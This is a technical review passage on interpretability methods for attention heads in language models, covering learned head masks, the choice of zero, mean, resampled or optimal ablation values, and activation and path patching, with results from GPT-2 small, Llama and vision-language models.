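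To see where the bias comes from, suppose the loss depends on one gate as $2(1-g)^4$, with everything else fixed. Closing the head raises the loss from 0 to 2, but the slope is 0 when the gate is open and −8 when it is closed. A fit that uses only these two slopes would treat the head as useless when it is open and as four times too important when it is closed. (The sigmoid's own slope rescales both values but doesn't correct them.) Repeated sampling reduces the error because the head will sometimes be drawn closed, but it doesn't remove the error. The average slope is −4 if the gate is open half the time and close to 0 if it is nearly always open, while the correct value is −2.

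### Uniform gradient sampling

In the same example, the average slope over all gate values from 0 to 1 is exactly −2, which matches the true effect of opening the head. This holds for any smooth curve, because adding up the slopes along the way gives the total change:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g}\, dg = \mathcal{L}(g=1) - \mathcal{L}(g=0)$$

Li and Janson built uniform gradient sampling on this fact. Each gate has a learned probability $\theta$ of belonging to the final set, and the fit draws its value $g$ by this rule, with $w = \theta(1-\theta)$:

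| Value of the gate | Probability | If θ = 0.5 | If θ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform draw between 0 and 1 | w | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | θ − w/2 | 37.5% | 93% |
| 0 | 1 − θ − w/2 | 37.5% | 3% |

A gate receives gradients from the task loss only when its value is drawn uniformly. Draws of 0 and 1 keep the background nearly binary while the fit measures the other gates. An undecided gate is often fractional, so the fit yields a lot of information about it, while a nearly settled gate rarely disturbs the rest. The method is still approximate because several gates are fractional at once and can interfere with one another.

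Li and Janson tested it on the connections between components rather than on whole heads. In their representation, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. When a connection is cut, the later component receives a replacement for the earlier component's output, and most of their paper is about which replacement to use. They compared the method with ACDC, a single-pass gradient estimate and hard-concrete gates. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, goes through the connections one by one and cuts each one whose removal raises the loss by less than a fixed threshold.

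On the indirect-object task, uniform gradient sampling found a circuit of 385 connections with a KL divergence of 0.220 from the intact model. This circuit was 52% smaller than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence, and its divergence was 48% lower than that of the best ACDC circuit of comparable size. Uniform gradient sampling also beat the other methods, including hard-concrete gates, at every circuit size on both this task and a year-comparison task, whichever replacement value the experimenters used.

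The margin over ACDC probably arises because ACDC decides about each connection only once, given the ones it has already cut, while a fitted mask can close a gate and reopen it later. Hard-concrete gates can also reopen, but many of their parameters were still near zero after 10,000 batches, whereas nearly all of those from uniform gradient sampling had moved far from zero. Li and Janson suspect that hard-concrete sampling works because its fractional draws roughly approximate the average slope, not because of the L0 penalty that originally motivated it. It is less clear whether the advantage carries over to head masks, since GPT-2 small has only 144 heads to gate and the search is far easier.

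### Keeping a behaviour with few heads open

Each of these sampling schemes can be used with different objectives. The usual objective is to preserve a behaviour while leaving as few heads open as possible. If the fit succeeds, the open heads are sufficient for that behaviour.

A mask can be trained to make the model give the right answer, as in CHG, or to match the intact model's output distribution. Li and Janson prefer matching the distribution, because a mask trained for right answers can outperform the intact model by dropping heads that hurt performance on the task. This is a fault if the goal is to describe the whole computation, including its mistakes. But CHG relies on the same property to find interfering heads, so the better objective depends on the question.

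Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, reward both. Their loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \max(0,\; m - \mathrm{LD})\right) + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

where $\mathrm{LD}$ is the logit difference between the right answer and a distractor, and $m$ is the margin it should reach. The gates are hard-concrete, and there are 55,465 of them in GPT-2 small. They cover whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads and single neurons, and closing a block closes everything inside it. A closed gate replaces the component's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, so this mask chooses which components to patch.

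On the indirect-object task, the fit closed 76% of GPT-2 small's heads, leaving 34, and half of its MLP blocks. The remaining model still ranked the right name higher on 96% of prompts. On the year-comparison task, 9 heads were enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, the indirect-object mask closed 91% of heads and left about 92 open. CHG marked around a quarter of heads as facilitating on its syntax and commonsense tasks. These percentages don't show that one method finds smaller sets, because CHG's tasks are much broader and its closed heads contribute almost nothing, while closed heads in the other method contribute a plausible output from a similar prompt.

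Making the circuits this small reduced their agreement with the original model. On the indirect-object task, their KL divergence from intact GPT-2 small was 0.466, compared with 0.169 for Edge Pruning, an earlier method that puts hard-concrete gates on connections and removed 43% of heads. Edge Pruning's logit difference was 3.6, about what Wang and colleagues had measured in the intact model on their own prompts, while Haider and colleagues' was 5.0. Their mask appears to have found components that do the task somewhat better than the original model, rather than components that reproduce what it does.

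The rule for rounding gates is also a choice. Haider and colleagues keep a component if its gate is more likely than not to be above zero. At their temperature of 0.66, a component that barely passes would be fully open in about 4% of draws, but it is always fully open in the final mask. Voita and colleagues instead round a gate to 0 or 1, whichever it is more likely to equal exactly. With the same temperature and stretching, a gate with $\log\alpha = -1$ would be open under Haider and colleagues' rule and closed under Voita and colleagues'. The difference hardly matters if the gates have settled near 0 or 1, which is worth checking.

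Haider and colleagues fitted masks for Llama 3.2 1B with five random seeds and report that the selected heads were highly consistent. Individual CHG labels vary much more between seeds. The narrower tasks and the patched-in outputs may contribute to that stability, and five seeds are too few to rule out other solutions. On GPT-2 small, the method took about six minutes and 6 GB of memory, compared with 46 minutes and 33 GB for Edge Pruning.

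### Destroying a behaviour with few heads closed

The opposite objective is to remove a behaviour from the intact model by closing a small set of heads. These heads form a necessary set in the sense defined earlier, which can be quite different from the set found with a "keep" objective. If two heads are interchangeable, for example, keeping the behaviour requires only one of them to be open, but removing it requires closing both.

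Liu and Chu used this objective to study contextual entrainment, the tendency of language models to repeat material from their prompts. Given "Paris is part of France." and then the question "Which country is Tokyo in?", a model becomes more likely to answer with the sentence about Paris. In 2025 Niu and colleagues had used a learned mask to find heads behind this effect for single tokens. Liu and Chu extended the search to whole sentences with the loss

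$$\mathrm{softplus}(L_c - L_r) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_h \big(1 - \sigma(\ell_h)\big)$$

$L_c$ is the average log-probability per token of the context sentence, and $L_r$ is the same average for the answer the model gives without any context. The first term therefore falls as the model starts to favour its own answer over the copied sentence. The last term penalizes closed heads.

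A mask that closed every head would stop the copying, but it would also disrupt everything else the model does. The KL term discourages this by penalising any change in the model's next-token distribution when the prompt has no context sentence. The slope of the softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, shrinks once the answer is ahead, so suppressing the copied sentence further does little to reduce the loss. The slope shrinks gradually, although Liu and Chu describe the optimisation as stopping at that point. It is half its maximum when the two log-probabilities are equal and about 5% of its maximum when the answer leads by 3.

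They fitted a separate mask for each of 16 relations, such as city and country, in six models of seven to nine billion parameters. For each model, they then collected the heads that at least half of its 16 masks had closed, which made up 2% to 4% of the model's heads. The table gives averages over the six models. Entrainment is the rise in the context sentence's log-probability per token when the sentence appears in the prompt. The last two columns give accuracy in percent, with changes in percentage points.

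| Heads closed | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Random heads, as many as the shared ones | 2.01 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Heads from each relation's own mask | 0.05 | −6.8 | +1.4 |

The comparison with random heads is good evidence that the shared heads have a special role in copying, because closing the same number of random heads reduced accuracy more and did not change entrainment. But the shared heads account for only about half of the effect. The relation-specific masks removed nearly all of it, but they reduced accuracy more than closing the shared heads did. The random sets are not a proper control for these masks, because they were matched in number to the shared heads.

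The averages also hide a poor result for the base version of Gemma 2 9B. Closing its shared heads made the copied sentence less likely, cutting entrainment from 2.42 to 1.26. But accuracy with context rose only from 7.8% to 9.3%, and accuracy without context fell by 8.7 points.

### Keeping one task while losing another

A list of facilitating heads mixes together everything a prompt requires. To give the opposite of a word after seeing ten example pairs, a model has to work out from the examples that the task is antonyms, and it has to know the antonym. CHG would mark the heads for both. Nam and colleagues designed contrastive CHG to separate them. They wrote two versions of each task, one that conveys it through ten examples (in-context learning) and one that states it as an instruction, and fitted a single mask to retain one version and forget the other:

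$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}(g; \mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}, \lambda) - \mathcal{L}(g; \mathcal{D}_{\text{forget}}, \lambda)$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ on the right is the full CHG loss. A joint fit has an advantage over comparing two ordinary masks when several heads are interchangeable, because separate fits might keep different heads and so suggest a difference between the two formats that doesn't exist.

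Both losses in the formula contain the same penalty with the same $\lambda$, so the penalties cancel, leaving only the difference between the two negative log-likelihoods. The removal pressure that Nam and colleagues specify would therefore have no effect as written, and a head that matters to neither format could end with any gate value. The loss also has no lower limit. It keeps falling as the forgotten answers become less probable, even after the model has stopped giving them, and this can worsen performance on the retained format. Liu and Chu's softplus term guards against this kind of overshoot.

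Nam and colleagues tested the method on six word-pair tasks in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. They fitted each mask on five tasks and measured accuracy on the sixth, so a good result could not come from a mask that had merely adapted to the test task. Performance on the forgotten format collapsed, often to zero. The retained format survived less reliably:

| Held-out task | Examples robust when retained | Instructions robust when retained |
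|---|---|---|
| English–French | yes | yes |
| Present–past | yes | yes |
| Capitalisation | yes | no |
| Singular–plural | yes | no |
| Country–capital | no | yes |
| Antonym | no | no |

The singular–plural task shows that the separation can be uneven. When the mask retained the example format, accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. When it retained the instruction format, accuracy with examples fell from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. Nam and colleagues call the drop to 21% more modest, but it is modest only compared with the drop to 0%.

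Only English–French and present–past separated cleanly in both directions. For those two tasks, there is good evidence that learning from examples and following instructions each need some heads that the other does not. Nam and colleagues suggest that in the remaining tasks the heads that identify a task may overlap with those that carry it out. Another possible reason is that each instruction prompt also included one worked example, so a mask that disables learning from examples could lower performance on instruction prompts even if the model uses different heads to follow the instruction itself.

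## What replaces a removed head: zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

When a mask closes a gate, the later layers receive a replacement for the head's output. The replacement is the zero vector in causal head gating (CHG) and the head's output on a corrupted prompt in the masks of Haider and colleagues. It affects what the later layers compute, so a head's measured importance depends partly on which replacement is used. In GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task, changing only the replacement changes the average measured loss by a factor of up to 17.

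### Four replacements

Let $a_h(x)$ be the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream on prompt $x$ at a given token position. Each kind of ablation puts a different vector in its place.

| Ablation | Replacement for $a_h(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mu_h = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[a_h(x')]$, the average over a reference set of prompts |
| Resample | $a_h(x')$, for one other prompt $x'$ drawn at random |
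| Optimal | $c_h^*$, the constant that harms the model least |

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of the heads that emerge when a model learns to reason at length, write a head's output as its average plus its deviation on the current prompt:

$$a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Zero-ablation removes both the mean $\mu_h$ and the deviation $\delta_h(x)$ from the head's output. Mean-ablation keeps $\mu_h$ and removes only $\delta_h(x)$. Resample ablation also keeps $\mu_h$, but replaces $\delta_h(x)$ with the deviation from another prompt. Optimal ablation replaces the whole output with a fitted constant, which need not be close to $\mu_h$.

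Suppose head A writes 5 in some direction on every prompt, while head B writes 5 on half the prompts and −5 on the other half, depending on which answer is right. B's mean output is 0, so zero-ablation and mean-ablation are the same intervention for it. A's mean output is 5, so mean-ablation changes nothing, while zero-ablation removes everything the head writes.

Heads like A can arise because attention weights must add up to 1. When no token is relevant to a head, its attention must still go somewhere, and Li and Janson note that it may go to the marker at the start of the text. Earlier positions cannot receive information from later ones, so the residual stream at this marker is the same on every prompt. A head that attends only to the marker therefore always writes the same vector.

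The part of a head's output that counts as constant depends on the reference set. A head that detects arithmetic problems writes much the same vector on every arithmetic prompt. Averaging over arithmetic prompts includes that signal in $\mu_h$, so mean-ablation preserves it, whereas averaging over general text leaves most of it in the deviation from $\mu_h$, which mean-ablation removes. A researcher looking for the heads that identify a task could easily miss them by averaging over that task's own prompts.

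Researchers often average a head's output separately at each token position, which causes a problem when prompts differ in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the average there is that prompt's own output. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### A closed gate is zero-ablation

Nam and colleagues multiply a head's output by its gate and add nothing in its place:

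$$g_h \, a_h(x) = g_h \, \mu_h + g_h \, \delta_h(x)$$

A gate of 0 is therefore zero-ablation, and a CHG gate that ends near 0.02 is close to it. If later layers rely on head A's constant output, closing its gate raises the loss, so CHG labels the head as facilitating. Zero-ablation also makes the head look necessary. Mean-ablation has no effect, because the mean of a constant output is that same constant.

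Both results are correct, because the model needs the vector but not a head to compute it. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) use this fact to shrink models in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. They delete each mean-ablated head and add its average output to the residual stream as a fixed bias term.

A gate can also blend the head's output with any replacement $r_h$:

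$$\alpha_h \, a_h(x) + (1 - \alpha_h) \, r_h$$

With $r_h = 0$, this is CHG's gate. With $r_h = \mu_h$, it becomes $\mu_h + \alpha_h \delta_h(x)$, so the gate scales only the deviation from the mean. Changing head A's gate would then have no effect, so CHG would label the head irrelevant instead of facilitating.

The choice of replacement value is separate from the choice of how to learn the mask. Li and Janson trained masks with both hard-concrete gates and uniform gradient sampling, and combined each with mean, resampled, optimal and counterfactual replacements. CHG's loss also allows a mean replacement, which would only require computing the averages before the fit.

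Optimal constants restrict the choice of search method, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are closed. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, would need to refit the constants for every candidate circuit, which Li and Janson consider intractable. A mask fitted by gradient descent can learn the constants and the gates together. Li and Janson fit each head's constant before the output matrix, where GPT-2 small has 64 numbers per head, so the replacement can only produce outputs in directions available to the head. One constant for each of the 144 heads adds 9,216 parameters to a mask that otherwise has 144.

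### Deletion and spoofing

Every replacement removes the head's information about the prompt, but the value put in its place can do further damage. Li and Janson divide the damage into two effects. **Deletion** is the loss of information that the later layers needed. **Spoofing** is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model in a state that it never encountered in training.

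Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs, each with its own label, that relies entirely on one component to distinguish them. If the component's information is removed and the model responds sensibly, it gives each label a probability of 0.5. The KL divergence from the intact model is then $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output for the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite. The component is equally important in both cases, but the second measurement also includes the effect of giving the model false information.

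Resample ablation is especially prone to spoofing. For example, if the prompt is about Alice and Bob but one head's replacement comes from a prompt about Charlie and David, later layers receive one pair of names from that head and another from the rest of the model.

Replacing a head's output with a constant can also spoof the later layers. Zero is a neutral signal only if those layers treat it as one. Training with dropout, which randomly sets activations to 0, would encourage this, but Li and Janson point out that retraining changes the model under study and rewards it for spreading the same computation over many components. The mean can also be an abnormal value. Head B only writes 5 or −5, so its mean of 0 is a value the later layers never receive from it.

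Researchers often describe this problem as the model going "out of distribution". Li and Janson consider that description too broad for internal components, because their values are so closely related that almost any intervention creates a combination that never occurs naturally. An unusual combination is harmless if the later layers respond to it as they would to the original, but even an ordinary value can do harm if it comes from a different prompt.

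### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest loss

Let $\ell(c)$ be the average loss over prompts when the constant $c$ replaces the head's output:

$$\ell(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x;\, a_h \leftarrow c),\; M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered output is from $M(x)$, for example by KL divergence. The optimal constant $c^*$ minimises $\ell$.

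Now take any replacement $R$ that does not depend on the prompt. It may be a fixed vector, as in zero-ablation and mean-ablation, or a random one, as in resample ablation. Because $R$ is independent of $x$, learning that $R$ has the value $c$ does not change which prompts are likely, so the expected loss for that value is $\ell(c)$. Averaging over the possible values of $R$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_R[\ell(R)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_R[\ell(c^*)] \;=\; \ell(c^*)$$

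The inequality holds because no value of $R$ can give a lower loss than $c^*$. Zero-ablation, mean-ablation and resample ablation can therefore at best match the optimal constant. The proof does not cover replacements that depend on the prompt, such as the head's output on a slightly edited version of the prompt.

All these replacements remove the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above $\ell(c^*)$ to spoofing. But $\ell(c^*)$ may also include some spoofing, since any constant could mislead the later layers to some degree if the head always sends a strong and specific signal.

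The mean would be optimal if the model's output depended linearly on the head's output, with coefficients independent of the head's output, and the loss were a squared distance. Transformers are far from linear, and no formula gives $c^*$. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, so their constants only approximate the optimum.

Li and Janson acknowledge that, in a circuit, the fitted constants of optimal ablation could bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model with many dormant mechanisms would be wasting capacity. The risk is more serious for a circuit with thousands of fitted numbers than for a single head. They reduce it somewhat by fitting one constant per component, because fitting one per connection might add to the model's computational capacity.

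### Measured differences in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks separately on the indirect-object task. They compared the results with counterfactual patching, which replaces a component's output with the one it produces when the names in the sentence are changed. The rank correlation in the table measures how closely each method's ordering of the 156 components matches the counterfactual ordering, where 1 is an identical order. The losses are KL divergences from the intact model.

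| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

For the median component, using the best constant instead of zero removes nearly nine-tenths of the zero-ablation loss. Li and Janson attribute that part of the loss to spoofing, not to the removal of information the component carried. Mean-ablation does better, but using the best constant instead of the mean still removes about two-thirds of its loss.

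The rank correlations matter more than the size of the losses for finding important heads, since a method could overstate every loss and still order the heads correctly. Zero-ablation orders them quite differently from counterfactual patching. Mean and resample ablation have almost the same rank correlation, although resampling produces larger losses.

The correlations measure agreement with another method, not accuracy. Li and Janson consider counterfactual patching the best earlier measure of deletion because the edited sentence keeps most of the original context. But the replacement value depends on the prompt and can pass on useful information, and it also inserts the wrong names.

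Optimal ablation and counterfactual patching give similar losses for the median component, but their average losses differ by a factor of eight, probably because a few components have very large losses. Some of those components may be MLP blocks, so the averages are a poor guide to attention heads.

### The replacement changes the circuit

Differences between replacements can grow when an experimenter removes many components at once. Li and Janson used uniform gradient sampling to find circuits for the indirect-object task under four replacements, with a budget of 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections. The loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled outputs. The comparison did not include zero-ablation.

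The replacement also affects how good an existing circuit looks. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the circuit Wang and colleagues had built by hand. With the other replacements, the search found smaller circuits with losses 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built one. On a task of completing a span of years with a later year, the losses were 42% lower with optimal constants and 70% to 84% lower with the other replacements.

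Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, since the hand-built circuits came from careful study of the model and ought to score well. Another possible reading is that fitted constants compensate for whatever a circuit lacks, which would narrow the gap between good and mediocre circuits.

García-Carrasco and colleagues compared zero-ablation with mean-ablation on the task of predicting the third letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". Working backwards from GPT-2 small's last layer, they ablated each component in turn and left it out if this raised the KL divergence by less than a set threshold. At the same threshold, mean-ablation generally left a smaller model.

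With mean-ablation, the model still got every validation prompt right after all but two heads were removed and every MLP was kept. With zero-ablation, only about 20% of the model's parameters, not counting the embedding matrices, could be removed before accuracy collapsed. Each head holds about 0.23% of those parameters, so even if the whole cut came from heads, about 58 of the 144 would remain. A claim that a set of heads is "sufficient" therefore needs to specify what replaces the others. The two heads are sufficient when the other 142 output their means, but there is no reason to expect this to hold when the others output zero, which is what closed CHG gates approximate.

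### Where the choice matters less

Experiments on larger models have found much smaller differences between replacing a head's output with zero and replacing it with its mean. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) identified the five heads in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B whose removal most reduced performance on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They then removed these heads both ways. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the standard deviation over four random subsamples of the data.

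| Replacement | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

Zero-ablation does slightly more damage than mean-ablation, but the differences are within the variation between runs. Bair and colleagues chose the five heads by zero-ablation, so the comparison shows that heads important under zero-ablation stay important under mean-ablation, but not that a search with mean-ablation would have found the same five.

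In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) tested more models with a different intervention, ablating randomly chosen neurons inside the heads. A neuron here is a single entry of the vector that a head produces before its output matrix. The table gives accuracy in percent after they replaced half of the neurons. Mistral 7B predicts the next token of a text, RoBERTa Large fills in masked tokens, and ViT Base classifies images.

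| Model | Intact | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 17.9 to 27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 48.7 | 51.1 | 16.1 to 24.8 |
| ViT Base | 80.3 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

In the language model OPT 1.3B, the loss rose from 2.24 to 3.19 with zeros, 3.09 with means and at least 4.26 with resampled values. Pochinkov and colleagues also tried each neuron's most common value, which was slightly better than the mean in the language models but not in the vision model. Resampling was usually far worse, but their version was harsh because the replacements came from random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels rather than from other examples of the same kind.

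Park and colleagues found that mean-ablation did not distinguish between two groups of heads in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. One group contained five heads that had emerged during reasoning training, and the other contained five from the original model's circuit. Replacing either group's outputs with their averages lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50. They attribute the lack of a difference partly to the difficulty of building a suitable reference set when prompts vary in length, content and stage of reasoning, and they used zero-ablation for their main experiments.

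Park and colleagues' zero-ablation results on the same problems also show little difference between the groups. Zeroing a set of reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, and zeroing a set of original heads lowered it to 53.0. They interpret a large drop under zero-ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In GPT-2 small, the largest gap in average loss is between the optimal constant and the other replacement values, while the mean-ablation loss is about 69% of the zero-ablation loss. Neither Bair and colleagues nor Pochinkov and colleagues tested optimal constants, so zero and mean ablation could perform similarly in a large model and both be far from the optimum.

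The remaining disagreement is over how replacing with zero compares with replacing with the mean. None of these experiments isolates the cause, so the following explanations are inferences. The simplest is that the two replacements are often nearly the same vector. Pochinkov and colleagues observed that most neurons in the heads have values centred on zero, with a minority centred elsewhere, so a random selection contains mostly zero-centred neurons.

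The similarity of the prompts probably also matters. The GPT-2 experiments use a few sentence templates, so a head's average output at each position contains everything the template fixes, and mean-ablation removes little more than the names or dates. An average over varied text contains much less that is useful for any one prompt. Li and Janson saw a related effect with resampling. It did relatively little damage on the year task, where all prompts share one template, and much more on the indirect-object task, which has several templates.

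The way the five mathematics heads were selected may explain part of the agreement. Two of them account for most of the drop, and earlier work that Bair and colleagues cite found that these two tend to attend to the numbers in a calculation. The numbers change from problem to problem, so much of the heads' output should be deviation from the mean, which both ablations remove. Bair and colleagues also filtered out "universal" heads, whose removal damages many tasks at once. Zero-ablating a head that supplies a constant needed on every prompt would cause the same kind of damage, so the filter may have excluded the heads for which the choice of replacement matters most.

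There could also be a difference that accuracy doesn't show, because accuracy changes only when the model's answer does. A misleading replacement can raise the KL divergence considerably without making any correct answer wrong.

An experimenter can test whether the replacement value matters for a CHG mask by setting each facilitating head's output to its average, one head at a time, with the other gates unchanged. If the loss hardly rises, the head mattered mainly because it supplied a constant. If the loss rises about as much as it does when the head's gate closes, the label reflects information that varies between prompts. The averages should come from the dataset used to fit the mask. A second set of averages from general text would help to identify heads whose "constant" is a signal about the task.

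## Activation patching: what it measures and what it needs

Activation patching replaces a head's output with the same head's output on a second prompt, which the experimenter writes to differ from the original in one chosen detail. If the model's answer changes, the head carries information about that detail. Resample ablation draws the second prompt at random, so the experimenter doesn't control how the two prompts differ.

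### The procedure on one pair of prompts

GPT-2 small continues the indirect-object prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Call this the clean prompt. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt, for which the right answer is "John". Zhang and Nanda patched attention heads with pairs of this kind, as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every head's output at every token position.
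2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference (LD) between "Mary" and "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the output saved in step 1. All later layers recompute from the altered stream.
4. Repeat step 3 for every head, and average the results over many pairs.

The effect of head $h$ is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

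$$E_h = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. A negative score means the patch moved the model further from the clean answer.

GPT-2 small's mean logit difference on clean prompts is 3.56. The corrupted prompts swap the two names' roles, so their mean should be about −3.56, which makes the gap about 7.12. If patching one head raises the difference from −3.56 to −2.85, its effect is 0.71/7.12, or about 0.10. The model still predicts "John", but patching the head has moved the logit difference a tenth of the way to its clean value, which favors "Mary".

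Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Every head they detected belonged to the circuit Wang and colleagues had found, but they detected only one of the three name movers, so a sweep over single heads can miss important parts of a circuit.

Researchers also describe this procedure as causal mediation analysis and call the change in the output a head's indirect effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses a version for tasks that the model learns from examples. A clean antonym prompt contains "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?", and the corrupted prompt breaks the pattern with "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?". The patch inserts the head's average output over clean runs, $\bar a_h$, and the score is the rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

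$$\mathrm{CIE}_h = P(y \mid \text{corrupted},\; a_h \leftarrow \bar a_h) - P(y \mid \text{corrupted})$$

The average indirect effect is this score averaged over prompts and datasets. The score is not normalised, so how large it can be depends on how likely the right answer already was.

### Noising and denoising

The steps above describe denoising, which puts clean outputs into the corrupted run. Noising puts corrupted outputs into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda interpret denoising as a test of whether a head is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether the head is necessary to maintain it. If either of two heads is enough on its own, patching one head at a time finds both with denoising and neither with noising. If the two heads work only together, the result is reversed.

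Their toy example shows that denoising a single component can also restore the effects of earlier components it depends on. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so both appear necessary. Denoising the neuron restores the completion, but denoising the head doesn't, because the word at the second position is still random.

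Patching the neuron alone works because its saved output comes from a run in which it received both words. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, which may not include the earlier parts. The components it finds "carry" the answer in the sense used earlier.

"Necessary" also has a narrower meaning under noising than under ablation, because noising deliberately feeds the later layers false information. A model that could do the task without the head might still fail when the head's output encodes the wrong name.

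In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) show that a head that is "sufficient to restore" a behavior can be far from sufficient for it. They tested three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on pairs of images in which two objects had swapped places. Both images came with the same question, such as whether one object was to the left or right of the other. They denoised each head separately, ranked the heads by effect, and then mean-ablated sets of the top-ranked heads.

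| Model | Heads in the language decoder | Highest single-head effect | Median number of top heads whose ablation removes at least 90% of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 272 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Ministral3-3B | 832 | 0.32 | 7 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | 0.26 | 12 |

In Gemma, patching a single head could fully restore the clean answer's lead. But when Stöhr and colleagues kept only the top-ranked heads and ablated the rest, they had to keep 71% to 100% of the heads for the models to retain more than half of the behaviour. One likely reason is that the two runs used for patching share the same question and objects. Heads that identify which objects the question is about produce similar outputs in both runs, so patching ranks them low even though they are still necessary for the task. A different ranking, or a fitted mask, might find a smaller sufficient set.

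### Paths and gradient estimates

Patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads from it. Path patching restricts the change to one route. In the procedure described in *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and records what an earlier head sends to a later one, then runs the clean prompt and substitutes that signal only at the later head's input. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this is useful when component A might affect the output either only through B, or directly while B boosts or cancels part of its signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but path patching can show whether A has a direct route to the output.

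Attribution patching saves time by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient:

$$\text{effect}_h \approx \left(a_h^{\text{clean}} - a_h^{\text{corrupted}}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{a_h} m$$

Here $m$ is the score, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every head, whereas exact patching needs another forward pass for each head. The estimate assumes the score changes linearly between the two outputs. It can therefore go wrong in the same way as a straight-through gate, which also uses the slope at one end of a curve.

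The accuracy of estimated patching effects depends on the model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, where the estimates were often much too small, especially in early layers. They patched the attention output of whole layers, so the figures don't transfer directly to heads in a language model. Still, the gap between the two models is a reason to check a sample of estimates against exact patches before relying on the rest.

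### How patching differs from gating

Patching identifies the heads that carry the difference between two prompts, whereas a gate in causal head gating (CHG) reflects whether the task needs the head. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that recognise a political leader or determine that the answer is a country. Under removal pressure, CHG should keep all these kinds of heads if the model needs them. In the extreme case of a head with constant output, patching changes nothing, but CHG may still label the head facilitating.

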